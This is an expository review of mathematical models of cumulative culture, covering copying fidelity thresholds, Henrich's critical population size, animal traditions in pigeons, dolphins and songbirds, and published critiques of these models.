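# Copying fidelity, population size and combination in models of cumulative culture

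## What cumulative-culture models describe

Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that builds on earlier knowledge until no individual could have invented it alone. Tools and techniques are the usual examples, but languages, institutions and sciences also grow this way. This growth needs explaining because every generation starts out knowing nothing. It has to learn everything again before the people who know it die, and those people misremember some of it and teach some of it badly.

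The encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) says researchers began using formal mathematics to study cultural change in the 1980s. A model in this field is an imaginary population with a few rules for who learns from whom, how often learning fails and how often somebody invents something. The modeller works out, on paper or by simulation, whether knowledge accumulates or is lost. The main questions are how accurate copying must be, how many learners a population needs and how inventions combine. These questions now also apply to AI systems, since computers can copy some of the knowledge in those systems without error.

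In *Cultural learning* (1993), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues Kruger and Ratner gave the field its standard image, the ratchet effect. Someone starts a practice, others copy it fairly faithfully, someone modifies it, and the next learners copy the modified version. The name refers to a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because later learners start from earlier improvements and do not slip back. Their example was the hammer, which grew more complex through prehistory and, in the West, eventually led to the steam-driven pile driver. For the modern part of this history they relied on the historian George Basalla. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) objects that Basalla showed that new artefacts descend from older ones, not that artefacts grow more complex. The ratchet effect requires only that improvements last, so the further claim that complexity rises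 needs its own evidence.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) defines culture minimally as information that passes from one individual to another by social learning. Models divide this information into units called traits, such as a tool, a greeting or a way of lighting a fire. Traits resemble genes only loosely, because a child has two genetic parents but can try to learn a trait from any number of people, related or not, who all count as cultural parents. Traits also have no natural boundaries, so one modeller may treat an arrow as a single trait while another may split it into shaft, point and feathers.

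### Minimal and stricter criteria

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed competing definitions of cumulative culture and found four conditions common to all of them: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements. They also listed five stricter conditions that only some definitions include: traits depend on earlier traits; one line of traits branches into several, as projectile weapons did into bows and spear-throwers; people combine traits from different lines; a trait takes on a new function, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on the iron hinges of cathedral doors; and culture creates new problems to work on, as the car did for tyre makers. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, instead distinguishes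 between getting more out of natural phenomena already in use and bringing new ones into use. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that cumulative change also occurs in other species. They take open-endedness, the capacity to go on producing novelty, to be what is unique to human culture.

The clause about what no individual could invent goes beyond the four minimal conditions and is hard to check. In *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009) coined "zone of latent solutions" for behaviour already within the reach of a species' individuals, and placed chimpanzee traditions inside that zone. To show that a human skill lies outside the human zone, an experimenter would need a person who had grown up without any culture. Mesoudi and Thornton consider that experiment impossible and treat the clause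 as a consequence of their stricter conditions rather than as a separate test.

Few researchers now deny that apes have some kind of culture. According to Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the debate is now about which kinds of social learning and which cultural products apes have. There is less evidence of cumulative culture. Mesoudi and Thornton found only two animal studies that supported all four minimal conditions for cumulative culture. Both were on birds, and one has since come under close scrutiny.

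In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, Sasaki and Biro (2017) ran ten chains of homing pigeons. Each chain began with one bird, released 12 times from a site 8.6 km from its loft, enough for it to settle on its own route. They then flew it 12 times with a bird new to the site, replaced the first bird with another newcomer, and continued this way to a fifth generation. By the end, the routes were 1.2 km shorter than in the first generation. Birds that made as many flights alone shortened their routes by 0.05 km, and the routes of permanent pairs got slightly longer.

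Sasaki and Biro proposed that the birds pooled information and dropped changes that made the route worse, but a simpler process may be enough. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, programmed agents that head roughly for home, stay near a partner, remember landmarks and avoid sharp turns. These agents never evaluate a route, yet their routes also improved over the generations, because a newcomer with no remembered detour tends to pull the pair towards home. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, then simulated seven ways in which two birds might merge their routes and compared the results with the original flight records. Only plain averaging matched both the efficiency of the routes and the equal influence of old and new birds. With averaging, each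 earlier bird's contribution shrinks as new birds join. The newest bird supplies half the route, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so a chain of five birds did barely better than an average over two.

Whether this disqualifies the pigeons depends on the definition of cumulative culture. Banerjee and colleagues think it requires animals that can tell a better route from a worse one. Taken literally, the four minimal conditions require improvement, but don't require the learner to recognise it. Sasaki and Biro conceded that their birds became more efficient without doing anything more complex, and that no further improvement is possible once the route home is a straight line.

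### Gains, losses and what the models count

Most of the models rest on one piece of bookkeeping:

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ + *G*ₜ − *L*ₜ

*K*ₜ is the stock of knowledge in generation *t*, *G*ₜ is the knowledge that generation adds, and *L*ₜ is the knowledge that doesn't reach the next generation. A population that invents four techniques in a generation and loses five ends up with one fewer, however inventive it appears.

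Models differ in what *K* stands for, and therefore in what counts as a loss. In the most influential model, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004, *K* is the level of a single skill. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but occasionally someone does better through a lucky guess or an error. A loss in this model is a drop in skill level, so people still practise the craft but do it less well. Henrich derived from this a critical population size, the number of learners below which a given skill deteriorates. Other models track the share of people who hold a trait. A person either can or cannot make a fish-hook, for example, and the loss that matters comes when the last person who can make one dies without teaching anyone. These models therefore look for the survival threshold that copying has to exceed. Still others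 count traits or measure their complexity, and allow new traits to develop from old ones.

Skill levels and the number of traits can move in different directions. A village may keep all forty of its crafts while its potters get clumsier, or lose its only bow-maker while everyone gets better at fishing. Applying a finding about skill levels to the number of traits therefore requires further argument. The finding may also concern a different kind of culture. Mesoudi and Thornton classify Henrich's model as satisfying all four minimal conditions for cumulative culture and none of the stricter ones.

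In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2026) divide the field into models that search for the best version of a trait within fixed bounds and models that let a stock of traits grow. They criticise the growth models for treating every loss as neutral or harmful and for leaving out the problems that the traits solve. Under these assumptions, the stock grows without end once gains exceed losses. But a society may be better off for dropping a redundant tool, and the models would still count the change as a loss.

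### What fidelity means

Tomasello later wrote that many animals invent well enough but have difficulty keeping what they invent. The usual explanation for why humans keep more is transmission fidelity, meaning how reliably a learner acquires what another person knows. The term covers several different quantities.

Fidelity can mean the chance that a learner acquires a trait at all. If ten apprentices watch a potter and fidelity is 0.9, nine of them on average learn to make the pot. Fidelity can also refer to the size of the error, as when all ten learn to make the pot but the walls of their pots differ from the teacher's by a few millimetres. Charbonneau (2019) points out in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* that models of all-or-nothing traits generally set a probability that copying goes wrong, while models of measurable traits set a spread of outcomes around the original. Psychologists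 often use a third sense, the level of detail that the learner copies. An apprentice who copies only the finished shape is emulating, while one who also copies the potter's hand movements is imitating.

Confusing a failure to learn with a copying error leads to wrong conclusions. A teacher who prevents failures to learn does only good, because an apprentice who learns nothing contributes nothing. Copying errors usually lead to a worse pot but occasionally to a better one, and in Henrich's model these occasional successes supply the improvements.

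Charbonneau, a philosopher, asks whether anyone could measure fidelity across cases. He distinguishes episodic fidelity, the similarity between one person's trait and one learner's copy of it, from propensity fidelity, the tendency of a way of learning to produce close copies. He thinks both notions are usable as long as the investigator sticks to a particular tradition and question. He objects to the idea of a general fidelity that would belong to imitation itself, or to a whole species, regardless of what the learner is copying.

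Judging the fidelity of even a single act of copying requires deciding which differences count, because any two performances are alike and different in indefinitely many ways. Two people cracking nuts with stones may both face north, while one sits and the other stands, and their stones differ in weight. Inspecting the knowledge in their heads cannot settle which of these differences count. An archaeologist who studies how pots carry liquid may judge a copy excellent when a colleague who studies decoration judges it poor, and their judgments need not conflict. Researchers who study the tale of Little Red Riding Hood have compared versions by the sequence of events, by 72 separate plot features, and by wording. Two versions can match on one of these measures and differ widely on another.

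Studies also measure copying fidelity in units that can't be converted into one another. Linguists count the letters they must change to turn one word into another. Archaeologists measure shapes in centimetres and degrees, and one laboratory study had judges rate the similarity of spaghetti towers from one to seven. Charbonneau illustrates the problem by asking how many typing errors would equal a six-degree difference in the notches of an arrowhead.

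Even the standard ranking of imitation above emulation depends on the task. If the door of a puzzle box can be either lifted or slid open, and the experimenter records only which happened, imitators and emulators can score equally well. Imitators do better when the finished object does not reveal the actions needed to make it. They may do worse at stone-knapping, because every stone breaks differently and a learner who repeats the teacher's exact blows will spoil the tool. Understanding the intermediate goals lets a learner adjust to each stone.

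If Charbonneau is right, nobody has yet measured the copying fidelity that supposedly sets human culture apart. His argument still allows researchers to compare two ways of learning on the same tradition, then repeat the comparison across many traditions and several species to see whether the ranking holds. His criticism applies less to models, because a modeller who fixes one trait and one kind of error can define fidelity exactly. The risk is in applying a model's fidelity value to a real species, or applying a value from a model of the chance of learning to a model of the size of errors.

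Fidelity also differs from the stability of a tradition. A learner who fails once can try again or learn from someone else, so a tradition may last for centuries even if each attempt to learn it is unreliable.

### Losing, not finding and having to wait

If a technology stands still for a thousand years, its users may be losing knowledge as fast as they gain it. They may instead have kept everything but failed to find the next improvement, or that improvement may need something that does not exist yet. *K* stays flat in all three cases, so an observer who sees only *K* cannot tell them apart.

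The last case involves a serial limit, which arises when steps must follow one another and which extra workers cannot remove. People need cord to make a net, and they need fibre from a suitable plant to make cord. If each step takes at least one season to work out, the first net cannot appear before the end of the third season, however many people are trying. A larger group is more likely to find each step on time and less likely to forget cord-making in the meantime, but its members still cannot try out knots until someone has made cord.

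Learners, like inventors, have to take steps in order. Mesoudi and Thornton give the example of a student who has to master arithmetic before calculus. Better copying mainly reduces the loss of traits. It can also help people discover new ones, because they can build on the traits they have kept. But a group with perfect copying and more than enough searchers would still have to wait three seasons for its net.

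## How copying errors decide whether a trait survives

A craft such as net-making outlives its inventor only if others learn it. Any child may fail to learn it, and if too many fail, the craft disappears however useful it is. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) worked out how often learning can fail before a trait disappears. Their model tracks the share of people who hold a trait and covers only loss, since nobody in the model improves a trait.

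They were testing the assumption, common in research on animals and traditional crafts, that skills last because sons learn from fathers or daughters from mothers. In one review they cite, 33 of 46 reports of young primates learning from adults concerned infants and their mothers.

### One cultural parent

Suppose a share *x* of the adults can make nets, and each child picks one adult at random and tries once to learn. The child succeeds only if the adult has the trait, which has probability *x*, and the attempt works, which has probability *p*. The share of net-makers in the next generation is therefore *px*, and after *t* generations it is

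*x*ₜ = *x*₀*p*ᵗ

Because *p* is below 1, the share shrinks every generation. If *p* = 0.9 and everybody knows a craft at the start, 35% of the population knows it after ten generations and less than 10% after 22.

Trying again with the same adult slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If the adult can make nets, a child who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than 1. If the adult can't make nets, the child can't learn to make them from that adult, however many times it tries.

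### Several cultural parents

The outcome changes if the child makes each attempt with a different adult, again picked at random. A single attempt now fails with probability 1 − *px*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *px*)ⁿ. Every other child learns the trait, so the next generation's share is

*x*′ = 1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ

When the trait is rare, hardly any child meets two net-makers, so the right-hand side is close to *pnx*. The trait then multiplies by about *pn* each generation, spreading if *pn* is greater than 1 and dying out if *pn* is less than 1. Learners try to copy each adult *n* times on average, and a share *p* of these attempts succeed, so one holder of a rare trait passes it on to an average of *pn* learners. Epidemiologists use the same kind of threshold to predict whether an infection will spread.

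Growth slows as the trait becomes common, because more attempts come from children who have already learned it from someone else. Enquist and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the trait settles at the same nonzero share of the population from any starting share except zero. At or below the threshold, the trait always disappears. With only one attempt, *pn* equals *p*, which can never exceed the threshold.

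With two attempts and *p* = 0.6, *pn* is 1.2 and the trait survives. The share at which it settles satisfies

*x* = 1 − (1 − 0.6*x*)² = 1.2*x* − 0.36*x*²

Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives 0.36*x* = 0.2, so about 56% of the population has the trait. If children made both attempts with the same adult, the share would instead fall by 16% every generation until nobody had it. When everybody has the trait, 84% of children learn it either way. Once some adults lack it, children do better by trying two different adults, because a child who first picks an adult without the trait can learn it only from somebody else.

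With more cultural parents, a trait can survive even if each attempt to learn it is much less reliable. If children try ten different adults, the trait survives whenever *p* is above 0.1. A *p* of about 0.23 keeps it in 90% of the population, even though more than three-quarters of the attempts to learn from someone who has the trait fail.

### Two rescues for a single parent

Enquist and colleagues considered two ways in which a trait might survive with one cultural parent after all. The first is that the trait helps people to live longer, so that those who have it are around for longer as teachers. If holders survive *a* times as long as other people, the trait settles at

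*x* = (*ap* − 1) / (*p*(*a* − 1))

This is above zero only if *ap* is greater than 1. At *p* = 0.9, a trait must lengthen survival by more than 11% to last, and by 111% to stay in 90% of the population. Enquist and colleagues consider advantages of that size extremely unlikely.

The second rescue is that people who fail to learn the trait from others may discover it alone. If they do so with probability *s*, the trait settles at

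*x* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

To keep the trait in 90% of the population when *p* = 0.9, *s* must be 0.474, meaning that 47.4% of those who fail to learn the trait socially would have to discover it on their own. But then 47.4% of the population would have it even if nobody copied anybody, so copying would explain little about why it is so common.

Independent discovery also fails to produce a shared custom. If there are six equally obvious ways to open a nut, individuals working alone will between them find all six. With one cultural parent, the chance that two randomly chosen individuals use the same method stays below one in six. When Enquist and colleagues gave simulated learners more cultural parents, one method often spread through the population by luck, and the largest change came from adding the second parent.

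McElreath, Boesch and colleagues (2017) took a more favourable view of the same process in *Complex dynamics from simple cognition*. The animals in their model use contingent learning: they try a behaviour they have seen, keep it if it works and otherwise try to invent something. If the animals always recognise a useless behaviour and the environment never changes, the formula for the share of successful animals is the same as the one above. If only 1% of animals would find a trait alone and copying succeeds nine times in ten, the formula gives a share of about 9%, which is far from a universal custom but nine times what the animals would manage without copying.

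McElreath and colleagues call this rise in the number of holders the primary ratchet. Unlike Tomasello's ratchet effect, it leaves the trait itself unchanged. They also found that a second teacher greatly increased the share of the population with a working solution, to more than 80% with copying errors of 10%, even when invention was very rare. The condition *pn* > 1 explains why, since *pn* is 1.8 with two teachers and *p* = 0.9.

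At least one animal tradition seems to depend on a single parent. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, carry sponges on their snouts for protection while they search for buried prey. In *Multi-network-based diffusion analysis reveals vertical cultural transmission of sponge tool use*, Wild, Allen and colleagues (2019) compared four influences on which dolphins took up the habit: their mothers, their other companions, their habitat and their genetic relatedness. Learning from the mother had by far the most support, and the best model implied that practically all spongers had learned this way. However, the analysis could use only nine dolphins that had taken up sponging during the study.

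Sponging is also a minority habit, practised by 62 of the 415 dolphins in that analysis, and such a habit needs a much smaller advantage than a near-universal one. Kopps and Sherwin (2012), in *Modelling the emergence and stability of a vertically transmitted cultural trait*, simulated the Shark Bay dolphins in detail. Without any benefit to spongers, the habit lasted only if practically every daughter of a sponger learned it. A benefit of 5% was enough to sustain it at a copying fidelity of 96.25%, and a benefit of 10% at a fidelity of 92%. The simple condition *ap* > 1 gives similar minimum benefits of 3.9% and 8.7%. Learning from a single parent can evidently keep a tradition going if copying is very reliable and the trait is beneficial, a combination that Enquist and colleagues expected to be rare.

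### Luck in finite populations

The equations so far describe an infinite population, where chance averages out. In a real population, a trait can disappear even when *pn* is above 1. It is most at risk at the start, when only its inventor has it. With two attempts per learner and *p* = 0.6, an inventor passes the trait on to 1.2 learners on average, but about 30% of inventors pass it on to nobody. Others pass it on to one or two learners, who then fail to pass it on themselves. In a large population, about 69% of new traits die out before they become common.

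Enquist and colleagues report that the vast majority of new traits in their simulations failed to spread. They think this may explain why useful inventions by wild primates so rarely become traditions, which had puzzled researchers. They add that luck alone could account for the different customs of different chimpanzee communities. But at *p* = 0.9, still with two attempts, only about 27% of new traits would die out early, so the explanation requires animals whose copying is near or below the threshold.

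A trait that survives this early period can last a very long time, but not forever, because there is always some chance that a whole generation will fail to learn it. Enquist and colleagues calculated expected lifetimes for populations of 30, 50 and 100, with two attempts per learner and *p* between 0.4 and 0.65. A small rise in *p* turned short-lived traits into "virtually immortal" ones, and the change was sharper in the larger populations.

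At *p* = 0.6, a trait is much safer in a population of 100 than in one of 30. The larger population settles at about 56 holders, and chance typically moves that number by about five from one generation to the next. The smaller one settles at about 17 holders, and chance moves that number by about three, so a fairly short run of bad luck can eliminate the trait. A trait's lifetime therefore depends on the number of learners and cultural parents as well as on *p*, so the loss rate, which some other models use as a stand-in for fidelity, doesn't measure copying alone.

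Enquist and colleagues connect this result to Tomasello's argument that accurate copying explains the human ratchet. They say it had been unclear why better copying should lead to improvements, and they answer that people can refine a trait only while someone still has it. A trait that lasts a thousand generations therefore has far more chances of improvement than one that lasts ten. If so, a modest difference in fidelity between humans and other apes could have produced a very large difference in culture. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their model, in which traits persist or vanish without changing.

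### Why one successful person is usually a poor choice

Learners can choose their cultural parents rather than pick them at random. If they could always find someone with the trait without spending time or effort, the share of holders would settle at 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ within one generation. Enquist and colleagues regard this as the upper limit on what choosing well can achieve. Usually a learner has only an indirect clue to who has the trait, such as someone's success at hunting.

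They therefore compared a strategy in which the learner spends every attempt on a single successful person with one in which the learner spends each attempt on a different person picked at random. The table gives the share of the population that ends up with the trait under each strategy, calculated from their equations. The figures are for a *p* of 0.2 and a trait that doubles a person's chance of being successful.

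| Attempts per learner | All on one successful person | Each on a different random person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 0% |
| 7 | 58% | 57% |
| 8 | 66% | 70% |
| 10 | 79% | 84% |

The successful person is more likely to have the trait, but if they lack it, all the learner's attempts are wasted. Spreading the attempts across randomly chosen people avoids that risk. With very few attempts, however, copying the successful person works better, because random copying is then at or only just above its threshold. The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to find a successful person, which would count against copying one.

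A learner can also mix the two strategies, using some attempts to copy a successful person and the rest to copy other people. With ten attempts and *p* = 0.5, using all ten on the successful person is best only if having the trait makes success more than 512 times as likely. Meeting people at random but learning only from the successful ones does even more harm, because many unsuccessful people have the trait and the learner misses those chances to copy it.

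The calculation concerns whether a learner acquires a trait at all, so it does not show that people are wrong to copy experts. Most research on copying successful people has been about a different problem, in which learners already know several ways to make an arrowhead, for example, and want the best one.

### How accurate real copying is

Enquist and colleagues' conclusion about single parents depends on their assumption that *p* is below 1. If *p* were exactly 1, the share of holders would stay the same. The conclusion is also weaker in practice when *p* is close to 1. At *p* = 0.99, a craft with one cultural parent per learner takes 69 generations to lose half its holders, or about 1,700 years for humans.

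Repeated attempts can produce such values even when each attempt is unreliable. A learner who makes ten independent attempts with one teacher, each with a 50% chance of success, fails less than once in a thousand times. Enquist and colleagues accept that long training, like that of an apprentice sushi chef, may bring human copying close to perfection in some cases, and that a trait may only need to last until something better replaces it. The result that one parent is not enough therefore applies to the long run, and its practical importance depends on actual error rates.

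Their figures were rough. They judged from correlations between demonstrators and learners that a fidelity of 0.9 is rare in humans and rarer in other animals. These correlations are an uncertain measure of *p*, because a learner may resemble a demonstrator but have learned from someone else. They also cited errors of 15 to 25% per generation in birdsong, which researchers regard as one of the most faithful forms of animal copying. Young birds made these errors even after learning repeatedly from several tutors.

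Later work on swamp sparrows found far fewer errors. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018), in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, recorded 615 males in six populations in the eastern United States and looked for the simulated learning rules that best reproduced how common each type of syllable was. They estimated an error rate of 1.85%, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 4.7%. The true rate is probably lower, because the estimate also counts new syllables that immigrant birds bring in.

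If each sparrow copied a single adult with 1.85% error, a syllable type would lose half its singers in about 37 generations, not counting birds that produced it by accident. In the best-fitting simulations, young birds instead sampled about five adults and favoured the syllables most common among them. This preference helps keep errors from spreading, because a new mistake is rare at first. In these simulations, 8.6% of syllable types were more than 500 years old. The simulations assumed stable conditions, but recordings from the Hudson Valley provide some direct evidence that syllable types persist. Of the 19 types that at least two males sang there in 2009, 17 also appeared in recordings from the 1970s.

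Other birds copy much less accurately. According to *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents*, young zebra finches learn only about half of their song elements from their main tutor, and the songs of separate populations differ very little. Populations probably differ so little because the birds improvise too much for local traditions to form. A single error rate therefore can't describe all birdsong, let alone all animals.

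Some researchers doubt that traditions stay stable because of accurate copying. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, mention cultural attractor theory as an alternative to the idea of a fidelity threshold. In this theory, learners reconstruct what they have seen instead of duplicating it, and they tend to arrive at similar results because they have similar minds and face similar conditions. A child who misremembers a knot may still tie the usual one because it is the one that holds. The models above count such a child as having discovered the trait alone. Such discoveries can keep a simple trait common even if copying is poor, but they help less with traits that hardly anyone could work out.

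### Repeated learning and forgetting

Learners in the 2010 model have a fixed number of attempts and never forget what they have learned. If a fraction *f* of holders forgot the trait before they could teach it, the condition for survival would become *pn*(1 − *f*) > 1. With two attempts and *p* = 0.6, the trait would then die out if at least a sixth of its holders forgot it.

Real people can also relearn what they have dropped. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009), in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, treat this as a basic difference between culture and genes, since a person receives genes once but can abandon a trait and take it up again. A trait's success therefore depends on how long people keep it as well as how readily they learn it. A catchy song that everyone learns and drops within a month may lose out to a duller one that people keep singing for years. A 2009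 summary by the German science news service idw reported that culture has no equivalent of biological fitness, a single principle that predicts the winner in all cases. When people had many opportunities to learn, however, one simple variable did predict which version would prevail.

Repeated opportunities to learn can also make up for very poor copying. McElreath and colleagues extended their model to animals that live for many time steps and try again in each one until they have a behaviour that works. Even when half of all copying attempts failed and environmental change made every known behaviour useless once every ten steps on average, more than 80% of the animals had one that worked. McElreath and colleagues conclude that short experiments in which captive animals copy badly are little guide to whether the species can keep up traditions in the wild.

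This result is consistent with that of Enquist and colleagues, even though the animals learn from only one teacher at a time. They pick a new teacher at random in each step and, in this version of the model, live for about a hundred steps on average. An animal that keeps failing therefore has many cultural parents over its life, so *n* is large.

For the same reason, the number of others an animal can meet matters. In simulations where invention was very rare, McElreath and colleagues found that groups of about ten had fewer successful animals than groups of twenty or fifty. The disadvantage was large when one animal in a thousand changed groups per time step, a rate they consider more realistic for great apes. The disadvantage almost disappeared when one in ten changed groups, because the groups were then in effect a single pool of learners.

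## How the number of learners sets the skill a population can keep

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, asked whether the average level of a skill rises or falls from one generation to the next, whereas Enquist and colleagues followed a trait that people either have or lack. He built his model to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia, had so few complex tools when Europeans arrived. Researchers still dispute that history, but the model applies to any craft, and much of the later work on population size and culture extends or criticises it.

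### From one generation to the next

Suppose *N* people make nets, and the best of them has skill *B*. In the next generation, *N* learners all try to copy this person. Most end up below *B* and a few above it.

Henrich describes these results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. The curve peaks at the most common result, which is α below *B*. A skill that is hard to copy has a large α. The curve's spread, β, measures how much the learners' results differ, so it is small if they tend to make the same mistakes.

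The derivation needs only two facts about this curve. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, because the long tail pulls the average up. The highest of *N* results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the present generation's curve peaks at *m*, the average skill is *m* + 0.577β, and the best net-maker's expected skill is

*B* = *m* + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

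The next generation's curve peaks at *B* − α, so its average is *B* − α + 0.577β. Subtracting the present average leaves *B* − *m* − α, and the change in average skill per generation is therefore

Δ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many results to choose from. A learner with only one possible teacher starts, on average, from average skill and loses some of it in copying. A learner who can pick the best of several teachers starts above average, and the starting point rises with the number of teachers. Skill accumulates when this advantage outweighs the copying loss. If copying were exact, α and β would both be zero, and skill would neither fade nor improve, however many people were learning.

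### The critical population size

Setting Δ to zero and solving for *N* gives the critical population size:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table shows this number for several values of α/β, together with the change in average skill per generation in a large and a small pool of learners. The changes are in units of β.

| α/β | Critical population size | Change with 5,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
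|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | +5.09 | +3.48 |
| 7 | 620 | +2.09 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +1.09 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.09 | −1.52 |

Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the required number of learners by about 2.7. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change in average skill per generation, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

Better copying can therefore make up for a much smaller pool of learners. If β is 1 and better teaching lowers α from 9 to 8, the pool can shrink from 4,550 to 1,670 without any loss of skill.

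At the critical size, the chance that anyone in a generation surpasses the person they copied is only 43%. Skill still holds steady because the long upper tail makes the gains larger on average than the losses. About one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher when α/β is 7, and about one in 8,100 when it is 9.

Simulations reported in the textbook chapter *Demography* confirm the formula. They give thresholds of about 639 and 4,806 learners for ratios of 7 and 9, compared with 616 and 4,550 from the formula. The simulated thresholds are slightly higher mostly because all the learners start with the same skill, so the first generation has nobody unusually skilled to copy.

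Henrich's most distinctive result, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that among the same 1,000 people, a skill with a ratio of 7 improves while skills with ratios of 8 and 9 decay. His example of a complex skill is making the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps and seven different tools. A one-piece spear is far easier to copy. If a pool of 5,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, spears may keep improving, but more slowly, while arrows get worse. Henrich illustrates this with a fall from 4,000 to 1,000, but by his formula a skill with a ratio of 9 is already declining slightly at 4,000.

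The formula also explains why errors of varied size help. With 1,000 learners and an α of 7, skill falls by 3.26 per generation if β is 0.5, rises by 0.48 if β is 1, and rises by 7.97 if β is 2. The next generation has nothing better to choose if all learners make the same mistake, but when mistakes differ widely it can ignore the failures and copy the luckiest result, provided learners can tell which result is best.

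Two skills can have the same ratio of α to β but differ in how hard they are to learn. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, compares a skill whose α and β are both 9 with one whose α and β are both 0.1. Both have a ratio of 1, so two learners are enough to sustain either, but learners of the second skill all come very close to their teacher. Vaesen therefore measures complexity by the average copying loss, α − 0.577β.

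*N* is the number of learners rather than the census population. Starting from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, Henrich left out children and assumed that men and women practised different crafts, which gave him about 1,000 learners. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduced this to 800. *N* can also be larger than a local group if people often meet and learn from members of other groups.

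Nobody knows the ratio for any real craft, although Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate it by experiment. He plotted ratios from 4 to 9, which the anthropologist Dwight Read objected greatly exaggerate the populations required. One example in Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* uses a ratio of 2, at which five learners are enough. The table shows how steeply the requirement grows with difficulty, but not how many people a particular craft needs.

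### From falling skill to lost tools

Because Δ is constant, average skill in the model rises or falls at the same rate forever. Real skill cannot fall below zero, and people will presumably abandon a craft well before it gets that low. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich's mathematics does not include the step from declining skill to the loss of complex tools. He adds that step informally, although his main conclusion depends on it.

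They also object that the model keeps α fixed as skill changes, so a crude bone point is as hard to copy as a fine one. If cruder versions were easier to copy, α would fall with skill until the decline stopped, and people would keep a simpler tool instead of losing it.

A population that shrinks also loses skills only if some of them were near the limit of what it could sustain before it shrank. If 20,000 people have only skills that 20 learners could sustain, cutting their number to 5,000 has no effect on those skills. Andersson and Read believe that foragers are in this position, because each band of a few dozen people must have every skill it depends on. Henrich's explanation requires at least some skills that one band could not sustain alone.

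One gifted person could not save a skill that a society has too few learners to keep. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 9, average skill falls by 1.52β per generation, so someone who surpassed the previous best by 10β would delay the decline by less than seven generations. Henrich uses this to explain why a useful craft might stay lost for thousands of years even if people reinvented it several times. A craft lost by bad luck, as in Enquist and colleagues' small populations, could spread again once someone reinvented it.

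### Density and migration

Powell, Shennan and Thomas extended the model to many connected groups in *Late Pleistocene demography and the appearance of modern human behavior* (2009). They wanted to explain why art, ornaments, musical instruments and more elaborate tools appeared in the Late Pleistocene, without assuming any change in the human brain.

As Vaesen describes their simulation, each learner first copies a parent, with errors of the kind Henrich assumed. The learner may then try to copy another adult whose skill is higher than the learner's own. The greater the difference in skill, the more likely the learner is to choose that adult. The learner keeps the second result only if it is better than the first. Some people then migrate to other groups.

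Migration between groups had the same effect on skill as enlarging a single isolated group. A denser population or more migration could therefore raise the level of skill each group kept. A small band could sustain a difficult craft if enough people moved between it and its neighbours.

Henrich had also considered the case where a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. He found that the change per generation is *p* times the original Δ, so the critical population size stays the same. But if everyone copies a parent, *p* is zero and this equation gives no change, so it holds only if copying a parent loses nothing on average. If copying a parent were as lossy as copying anyone else, nearly all improvements would come from the learners who copied the best person, and their number would have to reach the critical size. If half the learners copied the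 best person, a skill with a ratio of 7 would need roughly 1,230 learners in total instead of 620.

### The long upper tail

Bentley and O'Brien, in *The selectivity of social learning and the tempo of cultural evolution* (2011), suggested that the effect of population size might come from two assumptions in these models: the Gumbel distribution and learners' strong preference for highly skilled teachers. They gave no formal proof, so Vaesen changed each assumption in turn.

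Henrich used the Gumbel distribution because the highest values from repeated large samples approximately follow it, even if the samples themselves follow a different curve. Andersson and Read accept this for the skill of the best person but see no reason why one learner's attempts should follow a Gumbel distribution.

The choice of distribution matters because the upper tail determines how much a population gains from extra learners. Very high results are much rarer in a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, than in a Gumbel distribution. If the two distributions have equal variance and a pool of 5,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, the largest average copying loss that the population can offset falls by 1.61β with the Gumbel distribution but by only about 0.56β with the normal distribution.

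Vaesen concluded that Henrich's result holds in a weaker form, because it takes a larger fall in population to explain the same loss of skill. Henrich had already checked his result with a logistic distribution, but this was a mild test because the logistic's upper tail is very similar to the Gumbel's. It is still not known which distribution real skills follow.

### Finding the best teacher

The assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person is unrealistic in a pool of thousands. Every learner would have to find that person, who would then have to train the whole next generation. Henrich defends the assumption as a severe test of his explanation, because if skill declines even when everyone copies the best person, it will decline faster when learners choose less well.

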